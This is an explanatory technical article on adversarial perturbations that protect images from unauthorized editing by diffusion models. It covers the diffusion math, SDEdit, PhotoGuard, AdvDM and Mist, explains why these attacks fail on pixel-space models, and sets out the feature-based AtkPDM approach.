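# Adversarial attacks on pixel-space diffusion models

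## Pixel-space and latent diffusion models, and what an attack on them tries to do

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images by starting with mostly or entirely noise and removing the noise a little at a time. A pixel-space diffusion model works directly on pixel values, while a latent diffusion model works on a compressed code of the image and then turns that code back into pixels. People use both kinds to edit existing pictures as well as to make new ones, so anyone who finds a photograph online can produce a convincing variation of it without asking its owner.

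An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the model's edit of it come out corrupted or unrelated to the original. The term "adversarial attack" comes from research on fooling image classifiers, but here the attacker is usually the image's owner, trying to protect it. Most published attacks target latent models and mostly fail on pixel-space ones. *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposed AtkPDM, the main method for overcoming that failure.

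### Adding noise and taking it away

Both kinds of model rest on a procedure that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed could produce high-quality images. Its first half, the forward process, mixes an image x with random Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The timestep t sets how much noise the mixture contains. It runs from 0 (none) to 1000 (almost pure noise), while ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0. The formula combines a chain of 1000 small steps, each of which fades the image slightly and adds noise of variance β_t. Multiplying the factors α = 1 − β for all the steps up to t gives ᾱ_t, so a single draw of noise is enough to compute x_t for any t without running the chain.

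Ho and colleagues increase β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, which makes ᾱ_t about 0.90 at t = 100 and 0.08 at t = 500. The image is scaled by √ᾱ_t, so at timestep 100 it keeps 95% of its original strength, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 (pixel values run from −1 to 1). At timestep 500 it keeps 28%, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96.

Training teaches a network, the denoiser, to predict the noise. Each training step picks an image, a timestep and some noise at random, forms x_t, and feeds x_t and t to the denoiser. The denoiser returns a prediction ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for its weights, and the training algorithm adjusts those weights to shrink the average squared error:

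L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Here E means the average over images, timesteps and draws of noise.

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1000 and works down. Each reverse step subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise z, whose size σ_t the designer fixes in advance:

x_{t−1} = [x_t − (1 − α_t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] / √α_t + σ_t · z

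The last step adds no fresh noise. The steps have to be small because many different images could have produced the same heavily noised image, and predicting the original in one step would give a blurred average of them.

Ho and colleagues used a U-Net as the denoiser. A U-Net shrinks its internal feature maps in stages, then enlarges them back to full size. The layers at the smallest size form its middle block, which combines information from distant parts of the image.

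### Working on a compressed code

Running a denoiser hundreds of times over every pixel takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest pixel-space models of the time took the equivalent of 150 to 1000 days on one V100 graphics card. They also observed that most of the bits in an image describe detail people cannot perceive, so a pixel-space model uses much of its computation on that detail.

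Their remedy was to train an autoencoder first. Its encoder compresses the image x to a latent code z, and its decoder rebuilds a close copy of x from z. The diffusion model then runs on z. The forward process, the objective and the reverse steps keep their form, with z_t in place of x_t:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

The decoder runs once, at the end of sampling. If the encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position, a 512 × 512 colour image goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. A factor of 1 gives the pixel-space model.

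A latent model's encoder gives an attacker an extra target. A change to the pixels reaches the denoiser only through the encoder, which can magnify the change. A pixel-space model has no encoder, and in *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) attributed the failure of the older attacks against pixel-space models to that difference.

Chopra and Chopra (2026) note in *Training Text-to-Image Models 3.6× Faster* that most image and video generators are latent diffusion models, and explain why their company, Linum, moved to pixel space. Nvidia's pixel-space text-to-image model in *PixelDiT* (2025) came close to the best latent models, and *PixelU* (2026) describes the remaining advantage of latent models as "a slight edge". In *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) credit the revival of pixel-space diffusion to better training recipes, networks that predict the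 clean image instead of the noise, and transformers, which have replaced the U-Net in the newest models.

Attack studies have mostly used older pixel-space models with U-Net denoisers. Xue and Chen attacked a 256 × 256 ImageNet version of Guided Diffusion, which OpenAI released with Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). They also attacked the first two stages of DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that generates a 64 × 64 image and enlarges it in two further stages, first to 256 × 256. Shih and colleagues attacked the DDPM checkpoints that Google published, each of which generates one kind of 256 × 256 image, such as churches, cats or celebrity faces, and takes no text prompt.

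### Editing with SDEdit

These studies try to disrupt the editing method from *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021), which turns rough coloured strokes into realistic pictures by starting the reverse process partway through. The editor picks a timestep t, adds noise to the image up to t with the forward formula, and then runs the reverse steps from t down to 0. The method needs no retraining. With a latent model, the editor applies the same steps to the image's latent code.

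The larger t is, the further the result departs from the input. At timestep 100 the picture is still clearly visible, and the denoiser only has to reinvent fine texture. By timestep 500 little more than the layout and the large areas of colour can be seen through the noise, and the denoiser fills in the rest with whatever its training images make likely. At timestep 1000 almost nothing of the input remains.

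Meng and colleagues measured this on stroke paintings. As t rose, the outputs came closer to real photographs and moved further from the paintings. They found that starting 30% to 60% of the way to pure noise (timesteps 300 to 600) worked well for reasonable inputs.

They also proved an upper limit on the distance between the input and the edit. The limit holds with high probability if the network's outputs stay bounded, and it shrinks as the noise shrinks. The proof covers a variant of the process that adds noise without fading the image. Because the limit applies to any input, including an altered one, an attack can do little to move the edit away from the original when the editor uses a small timestep. Larger timesteps loosen the limit, but the edit then departs from the original even without an attack.

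### The owner and the editor

Before publishing an image x, the owner replaces it with an altered version x′ that looks the same. The editor, who never sees x, downloads x′ and runs SDEdit on it without permission. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) called the alteration "immunization" and built PhotoGuard, a tool that applies it against latent models. They aimed to make malicious editing harder, accepting that nobody can stop it altogether.

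The owner wants a ruined edit and an invisible change. As an optimisation problem:

maximise over x′: d_edit(SDEdit(x, t), SDEdit(x′, t))

subject to: d_image(x, x′) ≤ δ

The first distance is between the edit of the altered image and the edit of the original. The second measures how visible the alteration is, and the budget δ is the largest value the owner will tolerate. Both edits should use the same random noise, because SDEdit produces different edits of the same image when the noise differs. The owner doesn't know which t the editor will choose, so attacks usually average over many timesteps.

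A large distance between the edits of the protected and unprotected images does not necessarily mean that the protection worked. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, set a stricter standard, under which full protection means that the editor gets a noisy, undesirable image unrelated to the original. They applied PhotoGuard to captioned photographs, edited them with the latent model Stable Diffusion 1.5, and scored how well each edit matched the text prompt. For 54% to 68% of the images, depending on the prompt and the score, the edit of the protected version matched at least as well as the edit of the unprotected one. In those cases, an editor who mainly wants the result to match the prompt has lost nothing, however different the two edits are. These figures do not carry over directly to a pixel-space model without text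 prompts, but an attack on either kind of model can change an edit without spoiling it.

### Budgets and projected gradient descent

The simplest budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a budget of ±16/255 lets each one change by at most 16 levels in either direction, about 6% of the full range. Xue and Chen tested budgets of 4, 8 and 16. This kind of cap is easy to enforce but only loosely related to what people see. Brightening a whole picture by 16 levels is much less conspicuous than adding grain of 16 levels to a clear sky.

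The standard way to search within such a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced for attacks on classifiers. PGD needs a quantity to increase or decrease. Using the distance between the two edits would mean computing gradients back through every reverse step of SDEdit, which is possible but so computationally demanding that Xue and Chen call it impractical. Many attacks therefore use the denoiser's own prediction error on the altered image, called the semantic loss in this literature. This is the training objective from above, except that the attack changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Raising this loss should make the denoiser's predictions worse, and those errors should add up to a bad edit.

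One PGD step computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to every pixel value, keeps only its sign, moves each value by a fixed amount η in that direction, and pulls anything outside the budget back to the edge:

new x′ = clip(x′ + η · sign(∇L(x′)))

If a pixel's original value is 120 and the budget is 16, the attack must keep it between 104 and 136. Suppose earlier steps have brought it to 135, the step size is 2, and the gradient at this pixel is +0.003, meaning that a higher value would raise the loss. The sign is +1, so the step takes the value to 137, and the projection then brings it back to 136. If the next gradient is negative, the value drops to 134. The gradient's size does not affect the step, which depends only on its sign. To lower the loss, an attack subtracts the step instead of adding it.

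### What the owner can see of the model

Computing that gradient requires full access to the denoiser. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the attacker in PGD as knowing both the model's structure and its weights. This is white-box access, and an owner has it for any model whose weights are public. In the black-box case, the owner cannot inspect the editor's model and may not even know which one it is. The owner then usually crafts the alteration on an open model and hopes that it also disrupts the editor's model.

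So far, that hope has mostly not been met on commercial services. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that none of the existing protections it covers worked against closed commercial editors. A successful white-box attack therefore shows that one model has a weakness, but not whether an image's owner could use it to protect the image from someone who can choose a different model.

### The scores and which way they point

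The owner wants the altered image to resemble the original, but wants an edit of it to differ from what the editor was hoping for. Researchers measure both goals with largely the same similarity scores. High similarity is better for the first goal and low similarity for the second.

| Score | What it compares | Altered image against original: better if | Edit after the attack: stronger attack if |
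|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Squared error pixel by pixel, in decibels | Higher | Lower |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure in small windows (1 = identical) | Higher | Lower |
| LPIPS | Activations inside an image-recognition network (0 = identical) | Lower | Higher |
| IA-Score | Embeddings from CLIP, a network that matches images with text (1 = same direction) | Higher | Lower |
| FID | Feature statistics of two whole sets of images | Lower | Higher |

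PSNR depends directly on the size of the change. Moving every value by the full 16 levels gives 24 decibels, and moving every value by 4 gives 36. LPIPS, as described in *AEROBLADE* (2024), passes both images through a classifier network and adds up the weighted differences between their activations at several layers, averaged over positions in the image. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, found that features of this kind agreed with human judgements of similarity far better than PSNR or SSIM did. LPIPS is therefore the most informative of the three about whether an alteration is visible.

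The scores for edits also depend on which image the edit is compared with. Shih and colleagues compared the edit of the altered image with the edit of the clean one, made from the same random seed. Xue and Chen computed SSIM and LPIPS against the original images, so even edits made without an attack score worse, because SDEdit itself changes the picture. With Guided Diffusion, edits of unaltered images had an SSIM of only 0.66. A low score in their results therefore shows little about the attack until one subtracts the score for the unaltered image.

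## Why attacks on latent diffusion models fail on pixel-space models

The first attacks available to owners date from 2023, and their designers built and tested all of them on latent models. They all use projected gradient descent within a per-pixel budget and differ mainly in the loss. Some losses depend only on the encoder, while others depend on the denoiser's predictions or the finished edit. In April 2024, Xue and Chen tried such attacks on pixel-space models and found that the edits hardly changed.

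### The losses behind the older attacks

PhotoGuard has two versions. Its encoder attack looks for an altered image x′ whose latent code lies close to the code of an unrelated target, such as a plain grey picture:

minimise over x′: ‖Enc(x′) − z_target‖²

Enc is the encoder. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* used 200 steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 16/255. The altered photograph still looks normal to a person, but the diffusion model starts its edit from something close to the code of a grey square. The text prompt still influences the edit. Given an altered photograph of two men and a prompt asking for a wedding, the model produced two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws.

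PhotoGuard's end-to-end attack works on the finished edit f(x′), and so counters the prompt as well:

minimise over x′: ‖f(x′) − x_target‖²

Each PGD step of the end-to-end attack needs gradients through the encoder, every denoising step and the decoder. This took more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has, so the PhotoGuard team computed gradients through only a few denoising steps. The attack was still stronger than the encoder attack. Over 60 edits, the average SSIM between the edits of altered and unaltered images was 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the encoder attack and 0.75 for random noise of the same size. *MIRAGE* attributes the later focus on latent models and their encoders partly to the end-to-end attack's computing requirements.

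Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, started from a definition that does not involve an encoder at all. For them, an adversarial example is the image within the budget that the diffusion model considers least probable. Nobody can compute that probability, p(x′), directly, but the training loss gives an upper bound on −log p(x′). Their attack, AdvDM, therefore raises the training loss, which is the semantic loss introduced earlier:

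maximise over x′: E ‖ε − ε_θ(z′_t, t)‖²

Here z′_t is the latent code of x′ with noise added. Each PGD step samples a new timestep and noise, so over many steps the attack approximately follows the average gradient. The theory behind it is loose because raising an upper bound on a quantity does not necessarily raise the quantity itself.

AdvDM nevertheless worked well on a latent model. Liang and colleagues tested it against textual inversion, which learns a made-up word for a subject from a few images and then generates new pictures from that word. For photographs of aeroplanes, the FID between generated and source images was 54 both without an attack and with a budget of 2/255, but it rose to 117 at 4/255 and 186 at 8/255. More steps also strengthened the attack. At 8/255, the FID was 123 after 10 steps, 186 after 40 and 212 after 1000.

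Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined the semantic loss with a loss on the encoder, which they called the textural loss:

maximise over x′: w · E ‖ε − ε_θ(z′_t, t)‖² − ‖Enc(x′) − Enc(y)‖

The weight w is 10,000 by default, and y is a target image. The choice of target matters a great deal. Against DreamBooth, which retrains the model itself on the images, a black target raised the FID from 274 to 326 with the textural loss alone, while a photograph of a building raised it to 498. Liang and Wu recommend targets with high contrast and sharp edges.

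Combining the textural and semantic losses helped against DreamBooth but not against textual inversion. Against DreamBooth, the default combination reached an FID of 445, compared with 393 for the textural loss alone and 376 for the semantic loss alone. Against textual inversion, the combination had the lowest FID, at 371, while the semantic loss alone reached 466.

Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, objected to AdvDM's goal. An image can be ugly without being improbable, they argued, so an attack that wants ugly results should aim for them directly. Their attack, released as Mist-v2, pulls the denoiser's prediction towards a fixed target T:

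minimise over x′: E ‖ε_θ(z′_t, t) − T‖²

T is the latent code of a busy black-and-white pattern that repeats one motif. A second version adds the distance between T and the latent code of x′, and Zheng and colleagues found this addition useful against SDEdit. At a budget of only 4/255, Mist-v2 covered the whole picture with chaotic patterns, while the older attacks put patterns in parts of the output and left the main content intact.

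Zheng and colleagues left out pixel-space models because they thought the available ones did not support customisation well enough to worry image owners. This was a judgement about which models people used, and it did not establish whether the attack would work on pixel-space models.

### A shortcut that skips the denoiser's gradient

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, made the semantic loss cheaper to use, and in doing so found a clue to what it exploits. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a product of three factors, up to a constant:

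(ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε) · (∂ε_θ/∂z_t) · (∂z_t/∂x)

The first factor is the prediction error. The second describes how the denoiser's prediction would change if its input changed, and the third describes how the noisy latent code would change if the image changed. Score distillation, a technique from work on generating 3D objects, leaves out the second factor. The attack still runs the denoiser to get the prediction error, but sends gradients back only through the encoder.

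This halved memory use, from about 16 gigabytes to 8, and cut the time per image from about 65 seconds to 30. The attack weakened very little. At the weaker of the main editing settings, edits of unaltered images had an FID of 62, AdvDM raised it to 252, and the score distillation version raised it to 243. An attack that worked by exploiting the denoiser's sensitivity to its input should have weakened much more without that information.

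Xue and colleagues also reversed the attack, lowering the semantic loss instead of raising it. This blurred the edits and made the attack stronger on several measures, even though a lower loss makes the noise easier to predict and would be expected to help the denoiser. With score distillation in both cases, lowering the loss gave an LPIPS of 0.54, against 0.51 for raising it, and an IA-Score of 0.71, against 0.78. By FID, however, raising the loss was the stronger attack, at 243 against 206.

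In a survey, 53 people ranked several methods, with 5 points for the best and 1 for the worst. Lowering the loss with score distillation scored 4.34 for the strength of the protection, while AdvDM scored 2.03. The perturbations from score distillation also looked more natural, scoring 4.55 to AdvDM's 2.94, because they tended to follow the edges already in the picture.

Xue and colleagues explain the blur with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Following the score distillation gradient downwards reduces the KL divergence between noisy versions of this one image and noisy versions of everything the model has learned to generate. In a simplified case where the model has only memorised its training images, adding noise blends those images together, and the altered image then moves towards their average, which is blurred.

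The argument is only a sketch, and it assumes the image can change without limit. But changing each pixel by 16 levels cannot turn a sharp photograph into a blurred average. The latent code can change much more than the pixels do.

### What happened on pixel-space models

Some of the losses above have no meaningful counterpart in a pixel-space model. Without an encoder, the PhotoGuard encoder loss becomes the distance between the altered image and the target image. Minimizing this distance can only move each pixel value up to 16 levels towards grey, which slightly lowers the photograph's contrast. The model can still edit the photograph as usual.

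The semantic loss carries over to pixel-space models, with the noisy image x′_t replacing the noisy latent code z′_t. AdvDM's definition of an adversarial example applies equally to both kinds of model, so nothing in the theory implies that the attack should fail. Yet when Xue and colleagues ran a gradient attack on Guided Diffusion in 2023, with 100 steps and a budget of 16/255, the model still edited the attacked images normally.

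Xue and Chen followed this up with a systematic test on six models. Their latent models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and DiT-XL/2, whose denoiser is a transformer. They tested the two ImageNet models, DiT and Guided Diffusion, on ImageNet validation photographs (1,000 according to the main text, 500 according to the appendix), and the other four on 400 anime pictures, artworks, landscapes and portraits. The attack did not alter the small version of the picture that the second stage of DeepFloyd IF takes as an additional input.

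For each model they attacked the images with the semantic loss, ran SDEdit, and compared the scores with those for unaltered images:

| Model | Kind | FID without attack | Change at 4/255 | Change at 8/255 | Change at 16/255 | LPIPS change at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | +70 | +134 | +181 | +0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | +68 | +134 | +181 | +0.42 |
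| DiT-XL/2 | Latent | 131 | +36 | +55 | +89 | +0.26 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel-space | 109 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.05 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | Pixel-space | 186 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +0.01 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | Pixel-space | 85 | +2 | −3 | +1 | +0.06 |

The gap is far too large for chance or the choice of budget to explain. The smallest budget changed the FID of the most resistant latent model by 36, while the largest budget changed the FID of the pixel-space models by 1 or 2.

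FID alone could miss a successful attack because it compares whole sets of images. If every edit turned into a different but natural-looking picture, the FID might stay low. But LPIPS and the IA-Score, which compare each edit with its own original, also hardly changed.

SSIM fell at 16/255, from 0.66 to 0.57 for Guided Diffusion and from 0.84 to 0.76 for the second stage of DeepFloyd IF. Some of this drop may be the perturbation showing through in the edit, since Xue and Chen compared the edits with the clean originals. The IA-Score for that second stage rose from 0.91 to 0.95, so by this measure the edits of altered images were closer to the originals than the edits of unaltered ones.

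The choice of models also helps rule out some other explanations. DiT and Guided Diffusion were both trained on ImageNet and work at 256 × 256, but the attack succeeded only on DiT. Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF were both trained on large collections of captioned web images, and again the attack succeeded only on the latent models. The denoiser's architecture doesn't explain the pattern either, since the attack succeeded on latent models with a U-Net and with a transformer. However, no two of the models differ only in the encoder.

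Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's end-to-end attack and the targeted loss of Mist-v2 on pixel-space models, and neither worked. They show only example pictures for these attacks, not scores, so the evidence is weaker than for the semantic loss. The end-to-end result is still informative because that attack targets the edit itself, so its failure can't be explained by a poor stand-in for the edit. However, its gradients take a lot of computation and may be inaccurate if they cover only some of the steps.

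In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-Based Mimicry*, a later workshop version of the study, Xue and Chen (2024) added that adaptive attacks also failed. These are attacks designed for pixel-space models rather than carried over from latent models.

### How the encoder magnifies a perturbation

The case against the encoder rests largely on three experiments by Xue and colleagues, all with latent models.

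Researchers measured how far AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist move the latent code when they attack anime pictures, artworks, landscapes and portraits. After scaling pixels and latent codes to comparable ranges, they divided the largest change in any latent value by the largest change in any pixel value. The code consistently changed more than the pixels, by up to about ten times. AdvDM's loss covers the encoder and the denoiser together, but the attack could increase that loss more easily through the encoder.

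*Rethinking and Defending Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise links the effect of these perturbations on edits to the "sharpness" of the autoencoder's latent space, meaning that a small change in the image can cause a large change in its latent code.

A large change in the latent code would not matter if the denoiser corrected it, so Xue and colleagues passed altered images through the encoder and straight to the decoder, without adding noise or denoising. The reconstructed images already had the same defects as the edits. They were distorted and garishly coloured after AdvDM, showed traces of the target pattern after PhotoGuard and Mist, and were blurred after an attack that lowered the loss. The damage was therefore present before the denoiser ran, and the denoiser mostly left it in the edit.

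In the last experiment, they bypassed the encoder and used PGD to change the latent code z directly, still with the semantic loss. They let each value change by up to 0.5 after scaling, nearly ten times the usual pixel budget. Although this is about as far as the encoder attacks had moved the code, the denoiser still made reasonable noise predictions. In further tests with budgets labelled 16, 32 and 256, SDEdit's outputs resembled the attacked input even at the largest budget.

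This result matters most for pixel-space models, because the attack bypasses the encoder and perturbs the denoiser's input directly. However, Xue and colleagues judged the result from example images and tested only the semantic loss, on a denoiser that works on latent codes. The result therefore shows that the semantic loss is a poor way to fool that denoiser, but not whether another loss would do better.

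Together, the experiments suggest why the older attacks fail on pixel-space models. In a latent model, the attack causes the encoder to turn a normal-looking image into the latent code of a damaged picture, which the denoiser then edits more or less faithfully. In a pixel-space model, the denoiser receives the altered image itself, plus noise. The perturbation budget keeps that image looking like the original, so a faithful edit of it looks like an edit of the original.

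### Whether the noise drowns the perturbation

That account still has to explain why the denoiser is so hard to fool. Xue and colleagues suggest that the random noise in its input may be responsible, and Xue and Chen add that training has made the denoiser robust to Gaussian noise of every strength. The noise may not hide the perturbation completely, though. If it did, no loss could make an attack work. The forward formula lets us check whether any of the perturbation reaches the denoiser.

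Suppose an attack changes all 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 colour image by 16/255 of the full range, which is 0.1255 on the scale from −1 to 1. At timestep 500 of the linear schedule, ᾱ_t is about 0.079, so the forward process shrinks the change to 0.035 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.96, about 27 times the size of the change at any one pixel.

However, the change affects all the pixels at once. Someone who knew the original and the pattern of the change could subtract the faded original, multiply each remaining value by the sign of the change at that point, and average the results. The change would contribute 0.035 at every pixel, while the noise would largely cancel out. Averaging 196,608 independent values divides the noise's standard deviation by the square root of that number, about 443, which leaves the change about 16 times as large as the remaining noise.

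The KL divergence expresses the same thing in general terms. Here it gives the average strength of the evidence, in a single noisy image, that the image came from x′ and not from x. The noisy versions of x and x′ follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and their means differ by √ᾱ_t · δ, where δ = x′ − x. For two such Gaussians:

KL = ½ · ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖δ‖²

In this example ‖δ‖² is 196,608 × 0.1255², or about 3,100, and the KL divergence is about 130 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm). A detector that was given both images and chose the more likely one would be wrong less than once in a trillion tries. With a budget of 4/255, the divergence is 16 times smaller, about 8 nats, and the detector would still be right about 98% of the time.

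The timestep makes a large difference. For the 16/255 change, the formula gives:

| Timestep | Size of the noise relative to the change, at one pixel | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 times | 13,500 |
| 300 | 10 times | 1,000 |
| 500 | 27 times | 130 |
| 700 | 95 times | 11 |
| 900 | 480 times | 0.4 |

At timestep 900 the noise does protect the editor. No later processing can recover information the noise has destroyed, so the limit also applies to the finished edits, and this perturbation could raise the share of ruined ones by at most about 36 percentage points. But the editor gains little, because almost nothing of the original is left to edit. At the timesteps people normally use for SDEdit, around 300 to 600, plenty of evidence of the perturbation survives.

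A rough comparison with latent models supports the same conclusion. An autoencoder that shrinks each side by 8 and keeps four numbers per position turns this image into 4,096 numbers. Even if the attack changed each of them by ten times the pixel change, ‖δ‖² would only be about twice as large as in the pixel-space example. With the same noise schedule, the KL divergence would also double, to about 260 nats. That difference seems far too small to explain why the attack ruins edits made with latent models but does nothing to edits made with pixel-space models.

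### What the denoiser does with the perturbation

The detector in this example has an advantage over the denoiser because it is given both images in advance. The denoiser is given neither and is trained to recover a likely clean image from a noisy one, so it may discard the perturbation even though the evidence for it is strong.

Suppose that the denoiser ignores the perturbation completely and recovers the original x from the noisy altered image. It has then treated everything else in its input as noise, including the perturbation, so its prediction is:

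ε_θ(x′_t, t) = ε + √(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) · δ

This prediction differs from the true noise ε by the second term. The squared error is ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖δ‖², which is exactly twice the KL divergence and equals about 260 at timestep 500. This error increases the semantic loss, as the attack is designed to do, but the editor still recovers the original picture with the protection removed.

A pixel-space model can therefore produce a perfect edit even when the semantic loss is high, so the loss is a poor guide for an attack. Xue and Chen's example edits are consistent with this. They observed that editing tends to remove the perturbation, and used this behaviour to build a purification tool, PDM-Pure.

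A simplified model shows which perturbations a good denoiser would remove. Suppose that the amount of some visual pattern varies from image to image with a Gaussian distribution of variance s², independently of everything else. The denoiser with the smallest average error then keeps this fraction of a perturbation that consists of the pattern:

ᾱ_t · s² / (ᾱ_t · s² + 1 − ᾱ_t)

A given pattern of fine grain varies very little across clean photographs, so s² is small and the denoiser removes nearly all of it. Overall brightness varies a lot, so the denoiser keeps nearly all of a change in brightness, and the edit is brighter by about as much as the input. The fraction kept never exceeds 1, so such a denoiser might remove a perturbation or pass it on, but it would never magnify it as the encoder does.

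Real images do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and real denoisers are imperfect, so an attack remains possible. At timestep 500, for example, a dark patch on a building could be a window or a doorway. The denoiser has to resolve it into one or the other, and a small perturbation might change which. A trained network may also respond strongly to inputs that were rare in its training data. Noise alone does not rule out an attack, so the robustness in Xue and Chen's tests is better understood as a property of how these denoisers respond to these perturbations.

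The randomness can also make a good perturbation harder to find. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) argues that a diffusion model's output becomes highly unpredictable at the fine scale at which adversarial attacks operate, which weakens even adaptive attacks. A change to the perturbation that helps with one noise sample may have no effect with another, or even weaken the attack.

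*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found a related problem in defences that use a diffusion model to clean images before a classifier labels them. The usual attacks on these defences average their gradients over many random draws, which can make the attacks ineffective and the defence look stronger than it is. Attacking selectively worked better. Attacks with the semantic loss also rely on averages over random noise, so some of their failures on pixel-space models may be due to a weak search.

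AtkPDM is the clearest evidence that the denoiser itself can be vulnerable. Shih and colleagues replaced the semantic loss with an attack on the U-Net's internal features, and this disrupted SDEdit on pixel-space models.

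## Choosing what to attack inside the denoiser

The semantic loss depends only on the denoiser's final output, the predicted noise. A U-Net computes many intermediate feature maps before producing that output, and an attack can target any of them. Shih and colleagues designed AtkPDM to target the middle block. The attack tries to maximize a feature loss, which is the distance between the middle block's features for the altered image and its features for the original.

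### Why the middle block

The older attacks caused most of their damage through the encoder, which a pixel-space model lacks. But Shih and colleagues noticed that a U-Net is structured much like an autoencoder. In the DDPM checkpoints they attacked, the first half of the U-Net shrinks a 256 × 256 colour image in five stages to an 8 × 8 grid, with 512 numbers (channels) at each position. Other researchers had already used this structure to speed up generation and improve its results. Shih and colleagues hypothesised that disturbing the features inside the U-Net would disrupt the edit.

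A U-Net only partly resembles an autoencoder. An autoencoder's decoder receives only the latent code, whereas the second half of a U-Net also receives the first half's feature maps through skip connections. These connections join levels of the same size, so fine detail can get from the input to the output without passing through the middle block.

The skip connections help explain why the output error is a poor target. To remove a perturbation completely, a denoiser has to include it in the predicted noise, so the semantic loss rises even though the attack has failed. The middle block need not change much, because the skip connections can carry fine detail past it to the layers that reproduce that detail in the output. A large change in the middle block is therefore a better sign that the edited image will show something else. Shih and colleagues do not make this argument explicitly, and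 it isn't conclusive, because later layers could still use what the skip connections supply to correct the change.

Kwon and colleagues found independent evidence that the middle block's features, which they call "h-space", matter for the content of the picture. Shifting the features in a given direction made the same kind of change to different pictures, such as adding a smile to a face. A larger shift made a larger change, and the same direction worked across timesteps. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) built their attack on these findings in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*.

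Kwon and colleagues also found that randomly shifting the features usually still gave realistic pictures. An attack on the middle block might therefore produce a believable picture of something else rather than a visibly broken one. However, an attacker searches for harmful shifts, so random ones are an imperfect guide to an attack's effects.

*Anti-Inpainting* (2025), which protects images against editing that repaints part of the picture, also rejects the predicted noise as the only target, but it uses features from the downsampling, middle and upsampling blocks together rather than the middle block alone. It averages the original image's features over several noisy latent codes to get a steadier reference. Shih and colleagues give a reason for attacking features, but they did not compare the middle block with other blocks, so the best choice of block is still unknown.

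### Computing the feature loss

Each time the attack evaluates the feature loss, it goes through the following steps:

1. Pick a random timestep t, and draw two samples of noise, ε for the original x and ε′ for the altered image x′.
2. Add the noise to each image with the forward formula, which gives x_t and x′_t.
3. Run the U-Net on both noisy images with its weights frozen, and keep the middle block's features, h and h′.
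4. Treat each set of features as a Gaussian distribution, with means μ and μ′ and covariances Σ and Σ′.
5. Compute the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, and change x′ to increase it.

The gradient in the last step involves only the first half of the U-Net and the middle block, since nothing after the middle block affects the loss.

On their poster, Shih and colleagues draw the noise separately for the two images. An early draft of the paper used the same noise for both in one formula and different noise in another. With shared noise, the distance would be zero when x′ = x, and any increase would be due to the perturbation. With separate noise, the distance is above zero from the start. This gives the attack a direction to move in before it has changed the image, but part of every gradient then comes from the random difference between the two draws. Much of that part should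 average out over many steps.

### The 2-Wasserstein distance

The 2-Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. Imagine pairing every sample a from the first distribution with a sample b from the second. The squared distance is the average squared gap within the pairs, for the pairing that makes this average smallest:

W₂² = min E‖a − b‖²

Multiplying out the square gives:

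E‖a − b‖² = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr Σ + tr Σ′ − 2 tr C

The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so tr Σ is the total variance of the first distribution. C is the covariance between a and b, and it is the only term that depends on the pairing. The best pairing therefore makes tr C as large as possible. For two Gaussians this maximum has a known formula, which leads to the closed form that Shih and colleagues use:

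W₂² = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ′^½ Σ Σ′^½)^½)

The power of ½ means a matrix square root. The last line of the paper's appendix derivation leaves out a trace, so anyone implementing the loss should use the version above, which matches the main text.

With one-dimensional distributions the matrices become single numbers. Take N(0, 1), which has mean 0 and variance 1, and N(1, 4), which has mean 1 and variance 4:

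W₂² = (0 − 1)² + 1 + 4 − 2 · √(1 · 4) = 1 + (1 + 4 − 2 · 2) = 2

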